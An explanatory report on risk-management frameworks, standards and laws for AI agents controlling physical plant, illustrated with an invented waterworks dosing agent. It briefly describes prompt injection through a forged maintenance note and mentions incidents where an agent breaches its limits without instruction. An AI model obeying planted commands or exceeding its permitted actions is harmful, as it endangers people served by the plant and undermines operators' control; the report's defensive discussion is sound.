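# Risk management frameworks for agentic AI in cyber-physical systems

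## AI agents in physical systems, and what a risk framework does

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and control a physical process. Examples include power grids, water plants, factories and the heating of a large office block. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls the process, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and payroll. In the last few years, engineers have begun to connect OT to AI agents, which are software built around an AI model that observes, plans and acts through tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. Once an agent is connected, its mistakes can affect a valve or a circuit breaker, so the plant's owner needs an orderly way to decide whether to allow the connection and on what terms.

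A risk framework is a procedure for identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks. Many frameworks draw on a risk taxonomy, which is a list of the ways AI systems can cause harm, sorted by category. A framework sets out questions in order (what the agent may do, how it could hurt someone, how often, what would stop it, and who is responsible) and requires someone to write down the answers, with evidence, before the equipment runs. Neither a framework nor a taxonomy makes a plant safe by itself.

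### One control loop and the site around it

The smallest useful part of a cyber-physical system is a control loop, such as one that keeps a tank of water at 60 °C. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the set-point, the target value an operator has entered, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a steam valve, makes the correction. The process (the water) warms or cools, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. The loop does not check whether the set-point is sensible, so if the operator enters 90 °C, it holds the water at 90 °C just as steadily.

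A real site has hundreds or thousands of such loops. Engineers commonly describe the whole with the Purdue model, which orders its systems in levels from the field devices up to the office network. The table follows the version in the joint guidance on AI in OT that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote with seven partner agencies. The waterworks column is an illustration.

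| Level | What sits there | At a waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | pH probe, flow meter, dosing pump | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that runs the pump | Small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screen where an operator enters the dose | Early warning of equipment trouble |
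| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of past readings, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Purchasing, billing, email | Agents and language models for business workflow |

The agencies find that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs) typically stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from lower levels. An LLM agent that writes a set-point breaks this pattern because it acts at level 2.

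Sites with dangerous processes add a protection system separate from the ordinary controls, with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process. It does nothing in normal running, but if the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, it trips the process by shutting the feed valve, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. A trip brings the process to a safe state, the condition in which it does least harm when something has gone wrong. Often that means switching the process off, but a reactor's cooling pumps have to keep running, and shutting off a power grid would itself be an accident. Functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly, has its own international standard, IEC 61508.

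### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Industrial equipment has made decisions without people for decades. A programmable logic controller, the small, rugged computer at level 1, follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, and the same inputs always give the same output. The engineer can list the branches and test each one.

An agent's loop looks similar. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, and updates its memory, repeating until a stopping condition holds. But in the reasoning step, a language model composes a plan on the spot, and that plan may be one that no engineer listed in advance.

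*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent carrying out an open-ended task at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that feeds more than 40 experimental stations. In a single request of a few sentences, the agent was told to find the range over which each of the machine's adjustable magnet devices had moved in the last three days, then move each device through that range and back while measuring the size of the beam. The agent found the signals it needed among more than 230,000 in the control system, fetched the records, wrote a script to move the magnets, ran it and plotted the result. Preparation took a few minutes, compared with the several hours that manual scripting typically takes.

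The agent could do this only because it had the tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "read this sensor" or "write this value". Joakim Eriksson of the Swedish research institute RISE says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see, and only as dangerous as what they let it do. Eriksson built a simulated timber kiln in which agents watched the drying, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. According to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*, when a moisture sensor began to drift, none of the AI models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged. A drifting sensor would also mislead an ordinary controller, but people want agents partly to notice such faults.

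An ordinary controller takes in numbers, while an agent also takes in text such as maintenance notes, shift logs and manuals. This is much of its appeal, since a good deal of what people know about a plant exists only in writing, but text is also a new source of error. Like a faulty probe, a note can supply a wrong number, but it can also contain an outdated instruction or a disguised command from an attacker. Planting such a command is called prompt injection, which CISA and ASD's ACSC count among the security risks specific to AI.

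An agent's output can also vary between runs, because developers usually build some randomness into how a language model produces its output. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites an optimisation workflow whose recommendations changed from run to run. One good run therefore shows a plant owner that the agent can get the task right, but not how reliably. Al-Refai and colleagues add that errors can accumulate over the iterations of the loop, because an early misreading goes into memory and shapes the next step.

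### Four places to put a language model

How much this matters depends on how directly the model acts on the process. It can analyse data, recommend an action to a person, adjust a conventional controller, or issue the actions itself.

The California ISO, which operates most of that state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, uses AI agents daily to analyze outage requests. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment, which take analysts around 40 hours to review. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that a group of agents now goes through the 500 or so next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, comparing them with past cases and flagging anomalies before the reviewers start work. The reviewers still make the final decisions.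 Khuhro is an executive of OATI, which built the system with the grid operator, and gives no figure for how often the agents miss a dangerous outage.

Agents that recommend actions are also in use. In Hangzhou, grid dispatchers type in a problem such as an overloaded substation, and an agent drafts a plan for rerouting the supply. In *An AI Dispatcher Comes to Hangzhou* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a shift leader says that dispatchers base their orders on these plans and issue them at least half an hour sooner than when they worked everything out by hand. The dispatchers formally make the decisions, but it is harder to know how much they still check the plans on the twenty-fourth hot day in a row, in a summer when demand has broken its record three times. Commercial products follow the same arrangement. Emerson (2026) launched five agents for power and water plants in July and says that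 they make recommendations while operators keep command.

When a model adjusts a conventional controller, the controller keeps running the process and the model occasionally changes the controller's target or tuning. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats this as the natural role for a language model in control, a slow supervisor above a fast inner loop. In its analysis, the model supplies a setting θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, the error in the command to the equipment is at most L × |δ|, where L measures how sensitive the controller is to the setting. A bounded error in the setting therefore produces a bounded disturbance, and control engineers have long known how to keep a loop stable under bounded disturbances.

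A stable system can still be unsafe, though. A dosing pump injects its target dose multiplied by the water flow, so L is the flow. With invented figures, a target 10 milligrams per litre too high, at a flow of a million litres an hour, steadily adds an extra 10 kilograms of chemical to the water every hour. The argument also needs a bound on δ, and Du and Chan acknowledge that large errors may be more common than a bell curve would suggest. They offer the result as a design template, not a theorem. Between calls to the model, the controller holds the last value it received, so the old value stays in force if a call fails.

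Evidence for this placement comes mostly from research. One system in the review by Neubauer and colleagues set heating and cooling targets in a real office. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) covers models that tune proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, the standard industrial type. It states that its benchmark does not establish plant readiness, because the benchmark leaves out measurement noise, the limits of real actuators and much else. Industry is moving the same way with other kinds of model. Evonik, a German chemicals company, has AI models, though not language models, that recommend operating conditions at live plants in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, operators review each recommendation, and the company is developing automatic transfer of the results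 to the control system.

In the tightest placement, the agent carries out the operation itself, command by command. The accelerator experiment is an example, although Hellert and colleagues configured the agent so that an operator must approve all write access to the control system. A small mistake there can lose the beam or damage hardware, and any interruption stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. A second American light source, at Argonne National Laboratory, also uses agents for instrument control, and Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* against relying on the agent to enforce physical safety limits. The evidence for agents acting without human approval is thinner and comes from lower-stakes systems. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports language models acting as controllers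 on a physical greenhouse testbed. Du and Chan find that guarantees generally weaken as the model comes closer to the fast loop, and are weakest when an AI model emits control actions directly.

In 2026 language models analyse and recommend in working control rooms, but they adjust and act mostly in laboratories, at test sites and on scientific machines where an operator approves their actions. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, which run to March 2026, four reached pilot level and none reported sustained operation. But in October Schneider Electric, Nvidia and HPE said they would develop industrial agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", as quoted in Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Owners do not seem ready for agents that initiate actions. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have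 Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a survey on AI in OT cybersecurity in which 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for a security function, and only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. Nozomi sells OT security and co-sponsored the survey, so it has an interest in showing that companies are unprepared.

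### Two traditions of managing risk

Plant owners can draw guidance from two fields that developed largely separately. AI risk management arose from problems with data and software, including models that reproduced the bias in their training data, leaks of personal information, toxic or false content, and misuse. Safety engineers, whose field developed in response to accidents, start from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment. They ask what could cause it, how often the equipment fails, and which safe state the process can reach in time.

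Safety engineering and AI safety can both define risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences, but they differ over which events to count. CISA and ASD's ACSC reserve the word "safety" for physical safety and set bias, fairness and harmful content aside. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the field aims to prevent harm from AI, defining it as safety engineering applied to AI excludes work that belongs to it, such as work on misinformation and loss of privacy.

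AI specialists know about the older discipline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites its long history in flight control and nuclear reactors and recommends several of its techniques. But *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds little work in the AI community to adapt system safety methods. The methods would also need changes. Classic functional safety deals with equipment that breaks or malfunctions, but a language model can write a wrong dose without breaking or malfunctioning. Car makers met this problem with automated driving, and a separate branch of safety work now deals with it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) describes this branch, which covers risk from a function that performs as built but is not good enough for the situation.

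The traditions differ in more than vocabulary because of four physical facts. The first is that many physical actions are irreversible. Content can also do lasting harm, but somebody usually reads it and decides what to do before anything happens. A pump acts immediately on the number it receives, and nobody can recall water that people have already drunk.

Physical processes also limit how long a system has to respond. Protection on a high-voltage line must act within a fraction of a second, while Du and Chan say language models operate on a scale of seconds to minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

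Shutting down a physical process does not always end the danger. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, and some chemical reactions continue once started. A provider can withdraw a chatbot while engineers investigate, but a plant needs something to take over from an AI agent, so the agencies ask for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

Finally, industrial equipment stays in service for decades, and much of it lacks the standard data formats that AI software expects. Neubauer and colleagues describe buildings that owners have refitted repeatedly without keeping proper records. A pump may outlast dozens of versions of the model that controls it, and each new version can behave differently on the same pump.

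### The waterworks example

Suppose a town waterworks lets an AI agent set its dose of sodium hydroxide (caustic soda), a strong alkali. The example and its figures are invented. Real waterworks add small amounts of sodium hydroxide to make the water less corrosive, because corrosive water can dissolve lead and copper from the pipes. Too much sodium hydroxide makes water that burns the mouth and throat.

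Every hour, or 8,760 times a year, the agent reads the plant's sensors and the latest maintenance notes, chooses a dose and writes it as the pump's set-point. The pump's own controller holds that value until the next hour. Of the four placements, this is the one in which the agent adjusts a conventional controller. At the outset nobody approves the individual changes, so the agent has more autonomy than the California and Hangzhou systems. For example, a technician might note that a pH probe has read low since its last cleaning. If the agent overlooks the note, or takes it to mean that the probe reads high, it could wrongly conclude that the water is too acidic and raise the dose.

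In this example, harm means over-dosed water reaching homes. This excludes wasted chemical and the slow damage that under-dosing does to pipes, although that damage affects the choice of safe state, because stopping the pump is reasonable for an afternoon but not for a month. A set-point is harmful if it would send over-dosed water to homes when the pump followed it and nothing else intervened. Suppose the agent writes one harmful set-point in every 10,000. The other 99.99% would be an excellent score on an AI benchmark, but a safety engineer would compare the error rate with the 8,760 doses a year and then ask what would keep over-dosed water from reaching the taps.

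## Choosing the frameworks, standards and laws that apply

An owner who wants to connect the dosing agent to the pump will find about ten documents that seem to apply, and not all of them are binding. The waterworks must follow any laws that apply. Some standards set requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a company that passes the audit receives a certificate. The rest is guidance, which an owner may follow in part or ignore. However, a purchase contract can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier, and after an accident a court may ask why the owner ignored well-known guidance.

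### The NIST framework

The nine agencies' joint guidance on AI in OT refers plant owners to the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary, and NIST calls it "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank and a waterworks start from the same text.

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing is continuous and covers the whole organisation, including its policies, who is responsible for each AI system and how much risk the organisation will accept. The other three functions apply to a particular system at a particular stage. People map a system by describing what it is for, where it runs and who could be harmed if it goes wrong. They measure its risks by testing and monitoring, and manage them by deciding which to reduce, accept or avoid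 and paying for the work.

At the waterworks, governing would produce a signed policy naming the manager who can grant or withdraw the agent's access to the pump. Mapping would show that the agent reads notes typed by technicians and that its output affects people's tap water. Measuring would produce a figure, such as the invented rate of one harmful set-point in 10,000. To manage the risk, the owner would compare that figure with the risk the company has agreed to accept, then perhaps restrict the pump or leave the agent unconnected.

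NIST lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve under the four functions. One outcome under measure that suits a physical plant well is that the organisation has shown that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. But NIST supplies no test for this outcome and leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance. Two waterworks could both follow the framework conscientiously even if one accepted an overdose every ten years and the other every ten thousand.

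NIST adapts the framework through profiles, each of which applies it to one technology or setting. It released the generative AI profile on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile sets out risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions against them. It deals mainly with what a model produces, such as false statements, harmful content and leaked personal data. The dosing agent would cause harm through a false statement too. However, a remedy like verifying the sources a model cites assumes that somebody reads the output before it has any effect, and the pump acts on the output without that check.

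### Two ISO standards, one of them certifiable

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which a company controls its AI, and follows the pattern of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. A company that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It must also choose controls from a list in an annex or justify leaving them out, audit itself, and report the results to senior management. An independent certification body can check whether the company meets these requirements.

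The certificate covers the company's routines, not its products. If the maker of the dosing agent holds one, the waterworks knows that the maker has a procedure for finding and treating risks, and that an auditor has seen it in use. The waterworks does not learn how often the agent writes a harmful set-point. A buyer used to safety equipment, where a certificate normally covers the device itself, could easily read too much into this one.

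ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance, so a company cannot be certified against it. It applies the ISO 31000 risk management process to AI. The company sets the context, then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, treats them, and keeps reviewing the result. It can use this process to carry out the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 42001 has special provisions for agents, and both cover injury as only one of many kinds of harm.

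### What NIST is adding and revising

On 7 April 2026 NIST proposed a profile for critical infrastructure. According to its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile would point operators to specific practices and help them pass on their requirements to developers and suppliers. The note lists four needs that are especially strict in infrastructure: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

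Deterministic behaviour means the same inputs always produce the same output, so an engineer who has tested a function can rely on the result. A system degrades gracefully if it loses its abilities step by step as conditions worsen. For example, the dosing agent might switch from choosing a new dose every hour to holding a fixed dose and calling an operator. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the process in a safe state.

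Determinism is the hardest of these for an agent built on a language model. Even with the randomness in its output switched off, a small change of wording in a maintenance record can change the dose. One of the note's eight examples suggests a way around this by pairing autonomous robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", so that the equipment around the AI is the predictable part. Only one of the eight mentions AI agents, and those agents respond to cyber attacks.

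Sheh and Stanley also invite infrastructure operators to name existing guidance that people would have to "reinterpret" before it could apply meaningfully to their plants. NIST is collecting the answers through a mailing list and a community of interest, according to the landing page for its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile since. The page for its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists a webinar on agents for NIST's software vulnerability database and a call for comments on a way of evaluating AI systems, but neither a draft profile nor a revised main framework. The main framework is under revision, so for now a waterworks has the 2023 text. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation,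 diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, but those deletions would make little difference to the control of a dosing pump.

NIST's work on agents has gone further in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile fits AI risks into NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and gives each item a priority from 1 to 3. NIST is now strengthening the material on agentic AI for the next draft. On 9 November 2026 it released a separate draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which classifies attacks and concentrates on agents. It is taking comments on that draft until 18 December. All this will help the waterworks deal with a forged maintenance note, but it will help less when the agent misreads an honest one.

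The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so readers will see the new terms in these newer documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not change documents they have already issued. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

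In US government documents from autumn 2026, "SI" (superintelligence) can mean even a modest program that predicts when a bearing will fail, although AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. An owner looking for current US guidance therefore has to search for both "AI" and "SI". For example, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the incident practices NIST and two other agencies issued in October use "SI control incident" for an agent that breaches its limits without instruction.

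### The standards a plant already follows

Most industrial sites followed engineering standards long before AI agents were available. IEC 61508 specifies how reliably electronic and programmable safety equipment must work, and how its makers must design, test and document it. Under this standard, each protective function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. IEC 61511 adapts those rules to the process industries, such as chemicals, and covers the separate protection system that shuts down a process. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial automation. Under it, an owner divides the plant's network into zones, restricts the connections between them, and protects each zone according to the capability of the attacker it must withstand.

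These standards are not laws, but regulators and insurers commonly expect them, and accredited bodies certify equipment against IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. They apply to the agent without any special provision for it. Under IEC 61511, an agent that writes set-points is part of the ordinary control system, and the owner has to design the protection system for when ordinary control goes wrong. A trip that stops the pump at high pH works the same way whether an operator, a drifting probe or a language model caused the overdose. Under IEC 62443, a link from a model in a supplier's cloud to the dosing screen at level 2 is a new path through several zones, and the owner has to restrict it or do without it.

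Different guidance applies if the agent is part of the protection system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function.

These older documents have a different gap. An engineer who follows IEC 61508 will specify what happens when a component fails, but the standard has no procedure for deciding whether a supplier's new version of a language model still interprets maintenance notes as the old one did, or who should be told about the change.

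### What the cyber security agencies recommend

The nine agencies tried to join the two bodies of guidance. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from which the previous section took its table of plant levels, appeared on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with two more American agencies and the cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

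1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff so that they can still run the plant without it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and whether an established technology would do.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with named responsibilities and tests on equipment that is not in production.
4. Embed oversight and fail-safe practices, so that the plant can bypass the AI and people remain responsible for functional safety.

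Much of the guidance from CISA and its partners is concrete enough for an engineer to use. They advise owners to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional control, to push data out of the OT network so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to it, and to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Their firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

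The agencies find that international technical standards for AI are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments", and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The three AI standards they list, all from the European standards institute ETSI, support this because they are all about cyber security.

Even a document written for plant owners reflects IT priorities. The agencies give an invented example in which an owner considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. They set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the only risk they record is that the company might replace equipment too early. A safety engineer would have started with the opposite error, in which the AI misses a failing generator and it breaks up while people are working next to it. The requirements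 listed under "safety and security" cover data protection, network bandwidth and false alarms.

In spring 2026, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued separate joint guidance on agents. It covers an agent's whole life, with advice for developers, vendors and operators. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, extend its autonomy in stages, and have it stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also warn that the relevant standards are immature and that rules made for human staff do not always work for agents.

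This guidance concerns agents in IT environments, and for OT the agencies refer readers back to the principles of December 2025. Those principles include agents in their scope, but their worked examples are predictive models that advise people, and the monitoring example has read-only access to the plant's data. Neither document directly addresses an agent that writes a set-point. The closest is a sentence in the spring guidance that recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Adding a strong alkali to drinking water is not a low-risk task, so on a plain reading the cyber security agencies of five governments advise the waterworks against the arrangement it has in mind.

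### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding law written specifically for AI, places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, can also be high-risk under a separate provision.

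The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must check its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The deployer, here the waterworks, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

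These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A water company should plan for December 2027 and check the consolidated text for changes, since legislators have already moved the date once. Separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as the one inside the agent, began in August 2025.

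Agents fit this scheme badly, starting with the term "safety component". The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The dosing agent meets the second half of the definition. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people around it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres. The dosing agent protects nobody, and the plant needs dosing to function, so a lawyer for the provider could argue that the agent is ordinary process control and not high-risk. The waterworks would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the definition in the body of the Act carries more weight than the recital.

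Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the maker of a general agent may not have a specific purpose in mind. If the waterworks buys an office assistant and connects it to the pump, it changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. The waterworks then legally becomes the provider, with duties it almost certainly lacks the staff to meet.

An exemption covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work for a person. Software that sorts maintenance requests into folders would qualify. An agent like the one in Hangzhou, whose plans dispatchers turn into orders, greatly influences decisions even though a person signs each one. Providers first judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they have a commercial reason to describe their agents as assistants.

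The United States has no federal law of this kind. Operators must instead follow rules for their sector, such as the reliability and cyber security standards for the high-voltage grid. Federal law also requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience. Rules like these apply whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI agent operates the plant.

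### Are the general frameworks too abstract?

Plant engineers often object that the general AI frameworks are too abstract to use, and the waterworks example partly supports them. An owner can go through all four of NIST's functions without finding a failure rate, a response time or a safe state for a dosing pump. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), finds that few guardrails have emerged to ensure that people understand and manage AI's most acute risks. In Britain, RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that there is no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe is building one with the government's AI Security Institute, using evidence from energy and water.

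Defenders of the frameworks reply that NIST left out such details on purpose, because a text for banks, hospitals and waterworks cannot set a value as specific as a pH limit, and that sector profiles should supply them. Safety engineering offers a good precedent in IEC 61508, a general standard that committees have adapted for the process industries (IEC 61511), cars (ISO 26262) and other sectors.

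IEC 61508 defines four integrity levels, gives each a numerical range of failure rates, and ties each to particular methods of design and testing. The committee that wrote IEC 61511 could adapt this scheme to chemical plants. NIST's framework has no equivalent, so an infrastructure profile would need either new measures or ones borrowed from the safety standards. In their concept note, Sheh and Stanley lean towards borrowing, since they intend the profile to "align with, contextualize, reference, interpret, adapt" existing guidance.

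The defenders' reply is also weak on timing. Almost four years after the framework appeared, infrastructure operators have only a concept note for a profile. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators need to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive. If they are right, an owner who waits for the profile may find the agent already built into the plant.

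The general frameworks are useful despite the charge that they are abstract. An owner who maps the dosing agent by NIST's method will ask where the model came from, what data the supplier sends back to its own servers, and which outsiders can put text in front of it. Safety standards do not lead engineers to most of those questions. If the same owner follows IEC 61511, they will name the hazard (over-dosed water leaving the works), decide how reliably a safeguard must stop it, and specify a trip with its own pH probe. The owner can then apply NIST's phrase "can fail safely" to that trip.

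The objection is sound about numbers and equipment, and an owner who treats a general AI framework as sufficient will have good paperwork but leave the pump unprotected. The sensible order for the waterworks is to start with the drinking-water law and other rules it must obey, then apply IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 to the plant with the agent in it, and then use the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894 to look for problems that those standards do not cover. ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful as a condition for choosing suppliers than as a safeguard on site. In the EU, before signing anything, the owner should also get the provider's written view on whether the agent is high-risk.

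| Framework | Force | What an organisation has to do | Does it address agents? | Does it address physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, under revision | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, and set its own tolerance | Not specifically | Yes, in general terms, without numbers |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary | Take proposed actions against risks peculiar to generative AI | Barely | Hardly; mostly content and information |
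| NIST critical infrastructure profile | Concept note only | Nothing yet | Yes, as an aim | Yes, through fail-safe operation and graceful degradation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | Run and audit a management system for AI | Not specifically | Only as one possible impact |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Apply a general risk process to AI | Not specifically | Only as one possible impact |
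| Joint principles on AI in OT | Voluntary | Justify the use of AI, test it off-line, keep people in the loop and a way back to conventional control | In scope, but the examples are predictive models | Yes, as its main concern |
| Joint guidance on agentic AI | Voluntary | Restrict agents' permissions and autonomy, and use them only for low-risk tasks | Yes, as its subject | Little; it concerns IT |
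| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Manage risk, document, log, and provide human oversight with a safe stop | No separate category | Yes, through "safety component" |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, though regulators often expect them | Set and prove the reliability of protective functions | No, but they cover the plant around the agent | Yes, as their subject |
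| IEC 62443 | Voluntary, certifiable | Divide the network into zones and restrict the links | No, but it covers the agent's connections | Indirectly, by keeping attackers from the controls |

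## Deciding what the agent may do and what people must approve

Once the owner knows which documents apply, the owner decides how much authority, if any, to give the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to ask whether an established technology would do, and to weigh security, cost, complexity and their own ability to maintain the system. In their guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest first asking whether a low-value task needs doing at all.

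### Does the waterworks need an agent?

Conventional controllers are an established technology for dosing. They can measure the pH of the treated water and adjust the pump, but they cannot read a technician's note about a faulty probe. The main reason to use an agent is that it can read such notes, and it does not need access to the pump to do so. The agent could read the notes every hour and tell an operator when the probe needs checking, while the controller goes on setting the dose. If the agent misread a note, a technician would check the probe unnecessarily.

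The cyber security agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, mainly because of doubts about the models' reliability. A model can give a plausible but false answer, and an operator who believes it could damage equipment or halt production. People also struggle to trace why a model chose an action, and the agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for OT. They add that AI can make actions depend more closely on one another, so that one failure sets off others.

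Choosing a dose is ordinary process control if an independent trip stops the pump at high pH, but without that trip, every dose the agent sets is a safety decision.

One argument for giving agents more autonomy is speed. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) observe that OT security guidelines leave intrusion response largely to human operators, while attacks on OT grew by more than 90% a year between 2019 and 2023. They consider automated response highly important. Another argument is that human oversight can make matters worse. ISO and IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, unaware that it is allowing for black ice.

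Both arguments have some force, but the need for speed is a reason to automate and only sometimes a reason to use AI. Plants have long used simple automatic trips, which engineers can test exhaustively, to handle emergencies that develop in seconds. AI is easier to justify where no simple rule can recognise the danger, such as an intruder hiding in normal network traffic. Neither reason applies to setting an hourly dose, which is not urgent and not hard to put into a rule.

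### The ladder of authority

An owner that still wants an agent can give it one of five levels of authority: read only, recommend, act after approval, act within limits, or act freely. These levels differ from the language model placements described earlier because they determine who makes the final decision. For example, an agent that adjusts a conventional controller might need approval for every adjustment or for none.

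An agent with read-only access to plant data cannot change anything, so its errors cannot directly move a valve. The owner can spend months comparing its output with what happens in the plant, at little risk. This arrangement fails when people stop looking for the faults they expect the agent to find. In the simulated timber kiln, no model identified the drifting sensor, and a crew that relied on the models would have missed it too.

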